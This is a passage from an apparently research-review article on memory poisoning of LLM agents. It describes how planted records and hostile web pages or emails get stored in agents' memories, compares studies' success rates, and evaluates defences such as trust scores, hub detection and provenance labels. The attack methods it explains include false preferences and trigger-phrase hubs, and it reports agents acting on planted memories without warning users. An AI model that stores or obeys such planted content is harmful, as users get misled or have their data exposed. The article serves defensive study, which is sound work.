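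None of the ordinary requests mentioned the victim, so even on MIMIC-III the protection came from records about other patients. Dong and colleagues suggest that these records helped because MIMIC-III questions are short and have much the same structure for every patient. Two questions about the cost of a hospital stay may differ only in the patient's number, which probably has little effect on the embedding. A genuine record of the same question about another patient can then be closer to the query than a planted record of a different question about the right patient. Drug and product names carry more meaning, so questions about the same drug are probably close together, with few records about other drugs between them.

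Planted records may also compete with each other. Dong and colleagues attacked a store that already contained records from an earlier attack on a different victim. The success rate fell from 50% to 30% on MIMIC-III and from 86.7% to 70% on eICU, with one pair tested on each. Part of the drop may be due to additional genuine records. They write that both the clean and the poisoned stores had 100 ordinary records, but the figures for the clean stores are identical to those from the main experiment, which used 50 ordinary requests.

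### Six genuine records

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) retested MINJA on a hospital-records agent, using two small and now old models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The adversary made two misleading requests, in 50 different wordings, and the agent retrieved up to three records. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama. When the researchers stored six genuine records before the attack, four on general health questions and two on the same patient, success fell to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and 0% with Llama.

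Increasing the adversary's requests from two to four made no significant difference, but retrieving more records did. The following results are for a store with six genuine records and four misleading requests:

| Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini: "injection" | GPT-4o-mini: attack success | Llama: "injection" | Llama: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 6% | 99% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% | 94% | 13% |
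| 10 | 100% | 38% | 98% | 27% |

Sunil and colleagues' "injection rate" seems to measure retrieval, at least in part. It rises when the agent retrieves more, and they say it fell because the agent was less likely to select the planted records.

The last row suggests that genuine records not only compete with planted ones for places in the search results but also give the model correct examples to follow. With six genuine records and four planted ones, a search that returns ten records can't leave any planted ones out. Yet the attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded only 38% of the time, compared with 62% when the memory started empty. The results for Llama also fit this explanation, because its attack success was zero even when its injection rate was 99%.

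However, the experiment used only one pair of patients and one test question, about the length of a stay in intensive care. Some of the figures are also hard to interpret. One rate is 6.67%, but if all 50 wordings had counted, every rate would be a multiple of 2%. The paper describes Llama's memory as also accumulating records during the test, so it may have held more than six genuine records.

The agent also ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, instead of comparing embeddings. Extra text usually increases a record's distance from a short question, so the planted records, which contained extra text, were at a disadvantage whatever they were about. The two genuine records about the patient could fill only two of the three places in the results, so the planted records could be missing only if at least one of the four unrelated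 health questions outranked them. With GPT-4o-mini, this apparently happened in most runs. An embedding model might well have ranked a planted record about the right patient above a general health question.

### Which genuine records compete

With few genuine records in memory, MINJA succeeded at similar rates in the two studies: 57% in Dong and colleagues' tests involving patients and 62% in Sunil and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini. The difference in models therefore probably doesn't explain why the later results differed so much.

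A simple calculation shows why the number of genuine records can matter less than their content. Let $p_i$ be the probability that genuine record $i$ is closer to the query than the planted record. The average number of genuine records ahead of the planted one is then

$$\sum_i p_i,$$

and under top-k retrieval the planted record is left out if at least $k$ genuine records are ahead of it. Suppose the agent retrieves three records. If the store has 3,000 genuine records on other subjects, each with a one in 10,000 chance of being closer, the planted record has a 99.6% chance of being retrieved. If it has only six genuine records, but each is as likely as not to be closer, the chance is 34%. (The probabilities are invented, and the calculation treats the records as independent.)

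In Dong and colleagues' shopping test, the extra records were like the 3,000. In the MIMIC-III test, the records were about other patients, but their wording was similar to the query's. Two of Sunil and colleagues' six records were about the right patient, and the other four also had an advantage under edit distance. A record's similarity to the query matters more than whether the two share a subject in the ordinary sense, although a shared subject is the most common reason for two texts to have similar embeddings.

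The number and wording of the planted records matter too. Dong and colleagues' adversary made 15 requests about each victim instead of two or four, and the final planted records looked like ordinary questions. Such records are more likely to be close to a later query, and several of them can take up most of the search results.

Sunil and colleagues argue that real hospital systems, with millions of records, would be much harder to attack. This would be true if many of those records resembled the questions users ask, as in MIMIC-III. But a new patient has few genuine records, and a question about an unusual drug may have no closely matching genuine record to compete with a planted one, however large the store is.

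### Larger stores and newer models

Later experiments support the view that crowding weakens an attack without reliably stopping it. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on GPT-5.4 a store of 1,000 genuine memories, including ones with the correct answers to the test questions. They adapted MINJA so that the misleading content came from outside material the agent read. Across 12 combinations of agent and memory software, the five records retrieved included one derived from this content in 88% of cases, and the attack succeeded in 48%. Without an attack, the agents did what the adversary wanted in 0.35% of cases.

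Correct memories were therefore available but often did not prevent the attack. One likely reason is that a store of 1,000 memories may contain only one or two that answer a particular question. The agent retrieves five records, so the planted one can appear alongside the correct ones.

Zang and colleagues also developed a stronger attack, which succeeded in 67% to 73% of cases in four set-ups with 1,000 genuine memories. When they increased the store from 100 memories to 3,000, the agent retrieved the planted record less often, with a drop from 99% to 77% in one set-up, but the attack still succeeded in 59% to 69% of cases. Retrieving fewer memories had a larger effect. When the agent retrieved only the closest one, the attack succeeded in 34% to 39% of cases. This agrees with Sunil and colleagues' results. However, an agent limited to one memory would also miss many useful ones.

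The same researchers tested whether the subject of the competing memories matters. They used a memory that gives older memories less weight and ran 100 sessions after the attack. The attack succeeded in 57% to 66% of cases when the new memories were on unrelated subjects, and in 49% to 59% when they were on related ones. The age penalty was the same in both versions, so the difference of seven or eight points comes from the subject of the new memories. This benefit is much smaller than the drop in Sunil and colleagues' experiment.

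The number of planted records also makes a difference. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a single MINJA record in stores of 2,000 genuine ones. In a plain vector store, the planted record ranked first for 45% of the targeted queries to a personal assistant, 36% of those to a financial agent and 6% of those to a medical agent. The attack succeeded in 45%, 29% and 6% of cases, respectively. These success rates were low mainly because the planted record, though always in the store, often did not rank first.

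In three memory systems that extract and rewrite information before storing it, MINJA succeeded in only 1% to 26% of cases. Some attacks failed because the harmful content was lost before storage. Mem0, for example, kept it in only 17% of attempts on the personal assistant. But in the financial agent with LangMem, another memory library, the content survived in 98% of attempts, yet the record ranked first for only 1% of queries. Rewriting may have made such records less similar to the queries, so competition with genuine records may not fully explain the failures.

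Having many genuine records offers little protection when the adversary can put planted records far from them. Wang and colleagues designed such an attack, which, like AgentPoison, depends on a phrase in the user's request. Its single planted record ranked first for more than 95% of requests with the phrase, even as the number of genuine records rose from 1,000 to 7,000. The genuine records were far from the planted one, so adding more of them hardly affected the ranking.

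Other tests found partial protection. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) increased the number of background records from 50 to 500 in their benchmark *MemPoison*, which happens to share its name with Wang and colleagues' attack. About a tenth of these records were from the same field as the attack. The agents gave the adversary's answer less often as the store grew, but still did so in 39% to 44% of cases with 500 records. The background records also diluted the useful genuine memories, which can be crowded out in the same way as planted ones.

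In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues filled the memory with an average of 48 ordinary conversations before some of their task sequences. With GPT-5.6 Luna, these conversations weakened the poisoning by competing with it for retrieval, but the effect varied across the five memory systems.

Competition from genuine memories also limits which subjects an attack affects. In one group of tests in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), agents retrieved planted memories for 94% to 98% of queries close to the memories' subject and 13% to 18% of distant ones. An agent may therefore seldom retrieve a planted record about invoices when a traveller orders a meal. But this gives little protection to users who ask about invoices, who are the attacker's intended targets.

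### Telling planted records from genuine ones

If competition from genuine records is unreliable, a system could try to keep planted records out of the store, but this is difficult because a planted record has to resemble genuine ones to be retrieved for ordinary questions. Dong and colleagues found that the embeddings of planted and genuine records overlapped too much for a simple similarity filter to separate them.

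They also had GPT-4o examine each request before the agent stored anything. In one version they told it to look for the kind of substitution used against the hospital agents, and in the other to flag anything potentially risky.

| Agent and data | Specific check: attacks flagged | General check: attacks flagged | General check: ordinary requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
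| EHRAgent, eICU | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| RAP | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Question answering | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The specific check was useless for the other two agents. The general check worked fairly well on eICU, where it caught 90% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6% of ordinary requests, but on MIMIC-III it would have interfered with two-thirds of ordinary work. A newer model might do better, but these results show that the same check can disrupt far more ordinary work on one dataset than on a similar one.

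Sunil and colleagues tried to block planted records with trust scores. A model first checked requests and answers for signs of manipulation. Each record that passed received a score between 0 and 1, based partly on whether its code was safe, whether it was relevant to the question and whether its answer was correct. The system stored only records with high scores and gradually lowered their scores as they aged.

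They ran 101 attack requests against this system with each of two models. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 records reached the scoring stage, and all scored 0.4 or less. The system rejected every one, including the genuine ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rejected 69 records and stored 82, of which 54 were planted.

The researchers conclude that the threshold for acceptance needs careful calibration. For Gemini, however, no threshold would have separated planted records from genuine ones. All 82 stored records, planted and genuine alike, scored exactly 1.0, and all the rejected ones scored 0.4 or less. The score measured the model's confidence in a record, and the model could be as confident in a well-written false record as in a true one. Reducing the scores with age wouldn't help either, since the scores of planted and genuine records of the same age would fall at the same rate.

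GPT-4o-mini's strict filtering kept the planted records out in this test, but it also left the memory empty. Any planted record that got past such a filter would therefore have no genuine records to compete with. MINJA had succeeded 62% of the time with the same model when the memory was empty.

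## How does hostile content enter an agent's memory in ordinary use?

MINJA's adversary was a user who typed requests into the agent. An adversary without access to the agent can put hostile text in a web page, document or email that the agent will read for someone else. The agent's own memory software then writes the record. Five studies from 2026 followed such text from the first reading to the agent's later behaviour, and most of the agents they tested stored it readily.

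### From a web page to a stored memory

Suppose the traveller asks the booking agent to compare three hotels, and one hotel's page falsely states that the user always stays with its chain. The software gives the language model the page and the traveller's request as a single sequence of text, so the model can't reliably tell which parts came from the traveller. After the session, the memory software reads the transcript, finds what looks like a lasting preference and stores "The user prefers this hotel chain", so the hotel has changed the agent's memory without having access to it.

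Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four channels through which text gets into long-term memory.

| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A text that tells the agent to remember something | The instruction itself |
| Standing policy | Any new information, if the developer has told the agent to save what is useful | The model's judgement of what is useful |
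| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The model's summary of the session |
| Experience to procedure | A completed task that looks repeatable | The model's account of how it did the task |

The hotel's false preference could enter memory through the standing policy or through compaction, even if no text tells the agent to remember it. The model stores the statement because it looks useful, so a filter that searches for commands may miss it.

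When the traveller next books a hotel, perhaps weeks later, they see only a plausible recommendation. By then the page is no longer in the model's input, and the hotel may have changed or deleted it. The stored record reads like something the traveller said, and Dash and colleagues write that current systems have no robust way to track where a memory came from.

Agents that read hostile text without storing it often don't warn the user about it. *Hidden in Memory* examined the replies in such cases and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly rejected the text in 42% to 61% of them, while GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in at most 4%. In nearly all their other replies, those three models answered the user's question as if the document were harmless.

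Hostile records can also multiply. When an agent retrieves hostile text and acts on it, its account of the session may become a new memory with the same content. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five memory systems in MemoryDojo. In 40% of the later A-MEM tasks where the agent retrieved hostile text, it retrieved at least one copy, and in 8% it retrieved only copies. Deleting the original record would have left the copies in place.

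### Dormant false memories about users

*Hidden in Memory* tested six models that were current in May 2026 on 700 documents, including news articles, legal filings, patents and computer code. Each document contained hostile text meant to make the agent store one false memory. In 500 documents, the false memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal circumstances, such as a favourite brand or a debt. In the other 200, it was about how the agent should carry out tasks.

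When the models controlled their own memory tools, five of the six stored between 89% and nearly 100% of the false personal facts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64%. The same five stored 67% to 97% of the false task instructions, and Claude stored 6.5%. All rates were lower when a separate program decided what to save, because the hostile content then had to get past two models.

These rates depend heavily on the attack and on the software around the model. With a simpler attack from earlier work, DeepSeek V4 Pro stored 79% of the false personal facts, the two GPT models stored about 4% or less, and Claude stored none. GPT-5.5 also stored less when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude's or Gemini's software, which they had to imitate partly from leaked or reconstructed instructions.

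For the later stages, the researchers opened new conversations without the document and had another language model choose the relevant memories. The table shows how many of 100 attempts reached each stage when the new request was related to the false memory.

| Model | Personal facts: stored | Retrieved | Used | Task instructions: stored | Retrieved | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94 | 90 | 41 | 81 | 73 | 63 |
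| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 95 | 58 | 79 | 78 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 63 | 52 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 89 | 74 | 65 | 63 | 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99 | 94 | 69 | 83 | 81 | 66 |

The GPT models stored fewer task instructions here than in the main results, a difference the paper doesn't explain.

Across the five models, 206 attempts with personal facts failed, 137 of them because the model had the false memory in its input but didn't use it. With task instructions, 243 attempts failed, 189 of them because the model never stored the instruction. Claude accounts for 97 of those. Only 26 attempts with personal facts and 13 with task instructions failed at retrieval.

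Claude's advantage with personal facts came mainly from storing fewer of them. Once a fact was in its input, Claude used it 83% of the time, about as often as Gemini and more often than either GPT model. With task instructions, Claude was also the most cautious about acting on what was in its input. In a separate test that put the false instruction there directly, it acted on the instruction in 60% of related tasks, compared with 79% to 89% for the other five models.

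The paper's headline figure, that false memories led to the intended actions in 60% to 89% of cases, comes from this test, so it excludes attempts that failed at an earlier stage. The introduction mistakenly calls this figure a retrieval rate.

### Unrelated requests

When a language model chose which memories to retrieve, it kept most false memories out of unrelated requests. This method produced the 13% to 18% retrieval rates for distant queries given in the previous section. Similarity search that returned five memories from stores of 40 to 60 retrieved the false task instruction for 98% to 99% of unrelated requests. It retrieved false personal facts for only 3% to 6%, less than the roughly 10% that random selection would give.

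The researchers attribute the high rate to a general similarity between requests to an agent and instructions about tasks. If they are right, a false instruction about invoices could be more similar to the request "Order me a meal for the flight" than most facts about the traveller are.

Most of these retrievals did no harm. *Hidden in Memory* estimates that with similarity search, up to 27.5% of attempts would succeed on unrelated tasks, but that figure is probably too high. It is based on Gemini's results for 12 memories that the language model had selected as relevant, and Gemini acted on five of them. When the researchers put every memory in the input, Gemini did what the adversary wanted in 7% of unrelated tasks.

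### Agents that remember more readily

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases, and used it to compare OpenClaw with Hermes. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an older open-weight model from OpenAI. Hermes stored the hostile content in 67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34%. Once the content was in memory, it influenced a related request in a later session 65% of the time with Hermes and 17% with OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack, and then averaging, gives an overall success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. (Dash and colleagues call the first stage "attack success" and the second "retrieval success", although the second measures behaviour.)

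They conclude that agents which write and retrieve more freely are easier to exploit. Hermes has a more permissive policy on what to save, and it loads its saved notes at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves a memory only if it decides to run a search. The explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two agents on one model can't establish a general rule. When OpenClaw doesn't search, it may also miss genuine memories along with hostile ones.

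The gap between Hermes and OpenClaw was widest for false statements that looked like ordinary facts, of which Hermes stored 65% and OpenClaw 8%. In the email, chat and web cases, the test software labelled the hostile text as outside data that the agent should not trust. Without such a label, agents might store more.

### Assistants that read email

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested assistants that handle email and calendars by sending them hostile messages and invitations. The tests covered 16 scenarios, five memory systems and four small or older models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash). The assistants stored the hostile content about 98% of the time. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, they later retrieved it for about 94% of the targeted requests. On average across all the models, the assistants did what the adversary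 wanted in about 60% of cases, though it is unclear from the paper whether this includes cases in which the memory wasn't retrieved.

Each memory held only five working days of messages, so the planted records had little competition.

Torres and colleagues also tested ordinary prompt injection, in which hostile text tells the agent to do something immediately. This text got into memory about as often, but it changed later behaviour in at most 17% of cases, largely because later requests seldom retrieved it. Similarity search therefore gives some protection against hostile text written without future requests in mind.

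ExpeL, a memory system that learns from past attempts, reacted very differently to the two kinds of attack. Poisoned memories had their lowest success rates against it, from 28% to 63% depending on the model. But it followed immediate prompt injections 92% of the time, while most of the other systems almost never did. Testing only one kind of attack would have made it look like either the safest system or the least safe.

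### Harm that no single record reveals

Gao and colleagues ran their 1,227 cases on ten models and three memory designs. The false content arrived in a user's message, a tool's result or a message from another agent. On average, the models gave the adversary's answer 63% of the time. Without the false content, they answered 94% of the questions correctly. The rate of adversarial answers ranged from 55% for GPT-4o to 67% for the newer GPT-5. Tool results and messages from other agents, which agents read routinely, did more damage than users' messages.

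The cases also differed in how visible the harm was when the agent stored the record.

| Type of false content | Adversary's answer, no defence | With a consistency check before storing |
|---|---|---|
| One plainly harmful record | 45% | 5% |
| Several records, each harmless by itself | 52% | 23% |
| One record that matters only in a particular later situation | 77% | 28% |

The check compares a new record with the agent's existing knowledge. It works well on plainly harmful records, but it can't easily detect harm that depends on a later request or on a combination of records. Splitting the content across records can also make an attack fail, because the later search has to return every piece. Under the defences that screen new records, 39% of the split attacks got into the store but failed for this reason.

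### Where attempts fail

The next table compares the stages across four of the studies. Each percentage in the last column covers only cases that passed the earlier stages, except possibly in the study by Torres and colleagues.

| Study | Stored | Retrieved later | Led to the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden in Memory*, personal facts | 91% | 94% | 68% |
| *Hidden in Memory*, task instructions | 62% | 96% | 86% |
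| Dash and colleagues, Hermes | 67% | Loaded without a search | 65% |
| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw | 34% | Not measured separately | 17% |
| Torres and colleagues | 98% | 57% to 100% | 60% |
| Yang and colleagues, memory empty at the start | 61% to 99% | 33% to 90% | 14% to 24% |
| Yang and colleagues, about 48 earlier conversations | 48% to 100% | 5% to 44% | 0% to 29% |

MemoryDojo's retrieval figures are lower partly because they cover all later tasks, whereas those from *Hidden in Memory* and Torres and colleagues cover only requests related to the planted content.

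When the memory is small and the later request is related, the agent stores and retrieves most hostile content, and the main protection is that the model doesn't always act on it. An agent with a fuller memory retrieves hostile content less often. The last row comes from sequences that mixed MemoryDojo's four kinds of work. In similar sequences with no earlier conversations in memory, Letta retrieved the hostile text for 56% of later tasks. With those conversations in memory, it retrieved the text for only 8% and never acted on it.

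Other systems gained less from the extra conversations. With Memora, the agent acted on the hostile text in only 5% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of the sequences. The 45% figure is the relevant one for an attack that needs to succeed only once, such as sending a confidential file to an outsider.

In most of these systems, the decision to store is a weaker point than similarity search. Software that is storing a record still has the original email or web page and could take the source into account, whereas a similarity search has only the record and the request. In *Hidden in Memory*, similarity search retrieved about 98% or more of the stored false memories for related requests. But models stored anywhere from 3 to 83 out of 100 task instructions, which shows that much stricter storage is possible.

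Stricter storage rules had uneven results in these studies. In *Hidden in Memory*, improved instructions cut the storage rate for false personal facts to 6% or less on all six models, but an attack adapted to those instructions raised the rate to 65% on Kimi K2.6. Torres and colleagues' strictest policy let through an average of 15% of hostile memories with three of their models and 77% with Llama.

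Existing prompt-injection detectors often miss false statements that contain no command. The best detector that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of hostile texts with recognisable signs of an attack but only 43% of those that read like ordinary information. In a similar test by Torres and colleagues, a detector flagged 85% of hostile messages worded as orders and 6% of those worded as facts or polite requests.

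### Which memory systems do best

Memory systems that break conversations into separate facts generally resisted hostile content better than those that keep the original text. Gao and colleagues tested three designs and found that a store of separate facts was the most resistant and a store of intact passages the least. In tests by Torres and colleagues, the only systems that ever failed to store the hostile content were Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite what they read. Yang and colleagues tried refined hostile texts on four models, and Graphiti, which returns short facts about relations, had the lowest rate of later attacks with all four.

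This resistance may come partly from forgetting. In MemoryDojo, the agents with A-MEM and Memora correctly answered 77% and 75% of questions about their earlier conversations, while those with the other three systems scored between 64% and 70%. A-MEM and Memora also retrieved hostile text most often. With only five systems, this pattern could be a coincidence, but it fits Dash and colleagues' comparison of Hermes and OpenClaw.

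### Outside the laboratory

Microsoft (2026) provides the clearest evidence of attempts on real users. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links in email traffic that led to AI assistants. They found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, each meant to make an assistant remember the company as a trusted or preferred source. All 31 were real businesses promoting themselves, in fields including finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Free tools made the technique easy to adopt.

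The prompts were typically behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a request already filled in, including the instruction to remember the company. Unlike text planted in a web page or email, this hostile text arrives as if the user had written it. A system that treats web pages as untrusted but user messages as trusted could still store it. Gao and colleagues included false content in users' messages, but Dash and colleagues excluded this route from their benchmark because their adversary can't send messages as the user.

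Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how often an assistant stored the instruction. It says that effectiveness varied by assistant and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviour in Copilot. Its examples of harm, such as a company choosing a supplier on a biased recommendation, are hypothetical. The report therefore shows that companies are trying to plant memories, but not that these attempts have changed anyone's decisions. It describes Copilot's memory as a list of saved facts that persists between sessions, and doesn't mention similarity search.

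Commercial assistants can also store hostile content. *Hidden in Memory* tried 25 of its attacks on the public websites of each of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases and Kimi in 22. The paper selected attacks that had already succeeded in its experiments, so these results confirm that the problem exists in real products but don't measure how often a typical attempt succeeds. In the main test, Claude had stored only 6.5% of the false task instructions.

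Dash and colleagues list three "real-world incidents", involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. The Azure case appears to be Microsoft's report on planted recommendations, which concerns links to several companies' assistants and doesn't describe a breach of Azure. The other two were demonstrations in 2025, one by the security researcher Johann Rehberger and one by Unit 42, the security research group at Palo Alto Networks. They showed that outside content could change what the systems remembered, but they weren't attacks on real users. In the Bedrock demonstration, the agent carried summaries of past sessions into new ones, so the attack didn't depend on similarity search.

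Torres and colleagues cite a June 2026 case in which hackers took over Instagram accounts by deceiving Meta's support chatbot. They use it to illustrate how easily false information can mislead an agent, not as an example of memory poisoning.

Security organisations now treat memory poisoning as a separate category of attack. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists it as technique AML.T0080, which Microsoft used to classify the planted recommendations. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" in its top ten risks for agentic applications. Context includes text that disappears when a session ends, so an incident in this category need not involve long-term memory or a vector store.

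## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Software can act against a bad record before storing it, while it is in the store, or when the agent retrieves and uses it. In tests on models from late 2026, the most effective defence let agents keep doubtful memories but stopped them from moving money or sending data on the basis of those memories. This defence acts at the last stage, but it relies on a label that the software must attach before storing the record.

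### Before a record is stored

Like the detectors in the previous section, screens that read the text of new records catch commands far better than false statements. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tests Aegis, a memory layer from Karunanidhi's own company. Its screen caught 83% of the indirect prompt injections in one benchmark and flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words. But it accepted all 360 plainly worded false statements that Karunanidhi added to LongMemEval histories. These statements made up 1.2% of the records and cut the accuracy of an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 from 85% to 30%. The screen could reject a false statement about a user only if it already had the correct information.

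A record's source is easier to establish. The software can label the user's own statements as trusted and anything from a web page or email as untrusted. The label has to stay attached when the agent rewrites the record, because the agent's summary may not show that the information came from outside. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that the platform, not the language model, should keep each record's source and history of changes. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that the software should fix a record's authority when it writes the record, so that summarising the record or planting several others that agree with it can't raise that authority.

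Giving each user a separate memory would block attacks like MINJA, which relied on a shared memory. But the agent couldn't learn from other users' tasks, and a semantic cache couldn't reuse one user's answer for another. Separate memories also wouldn't protect against a hostile email that the user's own agent reads. These are inferences from the design rather than experimental results, so it is hard to say how much useful learning an agent would lose.

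Pathak and Sharma tested a third measure, which rejects a record that is likely to become a hub. The software keeps a set of $M$ test queries and, for each query $q_j$, the similarity $\tau_j$ of its tenth-closest record. For a new record with key $x$, it computes

$$h(x) = \frac{\text{number of test queries with } q_j\cdot x > \tau_j}{M},$$

the share of test queries for which the new record would enter the top ten. It quarantines the record if $h$ reaches a limit, which the researchers set so that about 1% of ordinary documents would fail. With 5,571 test queries and 100,000 documents, a document failed if it entered the top ten for about four queries. The average is 0.6.

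| Type of record | Share quarantined |
|---|---|
| Hostile hubs for all subjects | 100% |
| Hostile hubs for one topic | 93% to 100% |
| Glossaries and overviews | 1.1% |
| Random documents | 1.2% |
| Natural hubs (the 1% of documents retrieved most often) | 86% |

The hostile hubs in the table were vectors with no corresponding text. When the hubs were made of actual text, the test caught 91% of them on average over five runs, and 79% in the worst run.

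Glossaries and overviews pass because they are rarely hubs and the test doesn't examine their wording. Natural hubs fail because they have the same geometry as hostile ones, and Pathak and Sharma leave that distinction to provenance. This makes automatic rejection risky. In a store of 100,000 documents, the test would quarantine about 1,200 genuine ones, including about 860 that are among the documents users' queries retrieve most. Running the test takes only 3.1% of the time needed to add a document.

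Pathak and Sharma also tried a version that checks each topic separately, in case a hub dominated one topic without standing out overall. It gave no reliable benefit with any of five embedding models. It caught 85% of the hubs made of real text, fewer than the simpler test, and with MiniLM it flagged a third of the glossaries and overviews. This is probably because text embeddings all point in roughly the same direction, so a record that moves closer to the queries on one topic usually moves closer to other queries too. Covid-19, a small, isolated topic, was the exception, and an effective hub there could escape both versions. With one embedding model, the simpler test caught only 58% of topic hubs.

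Hub tests also miss two of the three kinds of planted record described earlier. A record close to a single question appears in the top ten results for few queries, and one that depends on a rare phrase is far from ordinary queries. Pathak and Sharma (2026) prove in *Coverage Is Not Containment* that admission tests on single records cannot bound the combined effect of many records.

### Scanning the store for hubs

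An operator can instead look for hubs among the records already stored. The open-source detector from Habler and colleagues runs up to 10,000 sample queries and counts how often each record is among the 20 nearest, with more weight for higher ranks and closer matches. It then measures how unusual each record's count $h$ is. The usual form of this score is

$$z = \frac{h - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

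where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the counts from their own median. The constant makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations when the data are normally distributed.

Medians matter here because a large hub distorts the mean. If five records appear 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 times, the mean count is 22 and the standard deviation is 39, so the hub is only two standard deviations above the mean. The median is 3 and the MAD is 1, which gives the hub a score of 65.

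The detector combines this score with other signs, such as whether a record appears for queries on many unrelated subjects. Habler and colleagues tested it on two collections of about 5,000 images, each with ten planted hubs. The alert budget is the share of records that someone is prepared to examine. With a budget of 0.2%, or ten images, the detector found nine of the ten hubs. With a budget of 0.4%, or twenty images, it found all ten and raised ten false alerts. In a text collection of similar size, its first five alerts were the five planted hubs.

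Reviewing a fixed share of a store takes more work as the store grows. Habler and colleagues also scanned a million web passages with no planted hubs, where a review budget of 0.1% would have a person needlessly examine 1,000 passages. All of them scored below 10, while the planted hubs in the small collections scored 13 to 17, so the researchers suggest investigating only scores above 10. But they didn't plant hubs among the million passages, so the test doesn't establish that hostile hubs would score as high there.

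Scans can also miss hostile topic hubs when harmless hubs use up the alerts. In a test with 15 harmless general hubs and ten hostile topic hubs, the harmless ones took all ten alerts. A scan using only queries on the target topic found every hostile hub. Pathak and Sharma, by contrast, found that topic-specific checks add nothing, probably because their test has no fixed number of alerts. It flags every record over its threshold, so harmless hubs can't crowd out hostile ones. A topic scan also requires someone to guess which topic to scan.

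The method works less well when planted records make up much of the store, because they shift the baseline. Habler and colleagues measured the chance that a planted hub scores higher than a genuine record, which would be 50% by guessing. It was 100% when planted hubs were at most 2% of the store. At 20%, it averaged 86% over five collections and was 67% for computer code. In the MINJA experiments, planted records made up about a fifth of one agent's small memory.

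Scanning has one disadvantage that an admission test avoids, which is that a hub can mislead the agent until the next scan.

### Filtering and re-ranking what comes back

If a false record is already in the store, the search can still rank it lower because of its source. Aegis does this by adding a bonus for trust to the similarity. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score is

$$w_s\cos(q,k) + w_t\,T,$$

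where $T$ is 0.7 for records from the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted ones. A trusted record stays ahead as long as the untrusted one's lead in similarity is less than $0.7\,w_t/w_s$. In Karunanidhi's test, the planted records led the genuine evidence by 0.32.

| Weighting | Largest lead that trust can offset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30% |
| Default setting | 0.175 | 32% |
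| Stronger setting | 0.544 | 48% |

The default setting was too weak to have a measurable effect. The stronger setting helped, but it greatly reduced accuracy when useful information came from outside. In a test with no attack, Karunanidhi labelled the records that contained the answers as untrusted, and accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. The search retrieved none of those records for any of the 120 questions.

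The stronger setting may penalise harmless untrusted records more than planted ones. In one test it removed every harmless untrusted record from the results, yet in the main test planted records still made up 8.8% of the results, because they resembled the questions closely enough to offset part of the penalty. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the number of untrusted records in the results instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't tested this.

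A metadata filter removes records by user, date or category, no matter how similar they are to the query. Experiments by Subedi and colleagues show that filtering on the wrong category is dangerous. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das instead use metadata to detect coordinated attacks whose records look ordinary individually.

Keywords can also serve as a filter if the system retrieves only records that match the query in both a keyword search and a vector search. In the MemoryGraft experiment, a match in either was enough. But requiring both would mean that the traveller's allergy never came up for a meal order.

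Another defence is to have a language model screen each retrieved memory. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested such a filter with no attack under way, using LoCoMo conversations and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The filter withheld 2.2% of the memories it judged, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one. In a blind audit of 50 withheld memories, only two gave any reason for suspicion. The filter had little context for its judgements because it received a short extracted sentence without the question or the original conversation.

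The problem didn't show up in accuracy, which changed by +0.6 percentage points (95% interval −2.6 to +3.8), perhaps because many of the withheld memories weren't needed. Screening each conversation turn before storing it caused fewer false alarms and blocked 0.4% of turns. Running all four defences that Bhowmik tested together used 4.5% more tokens than running the agent alone. One of them, a source check, never blocked anything, but every turn in these conversations came from a user, so the test couldn't measure how much useful outside information such a check would block.

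### Comparing the retrieved records

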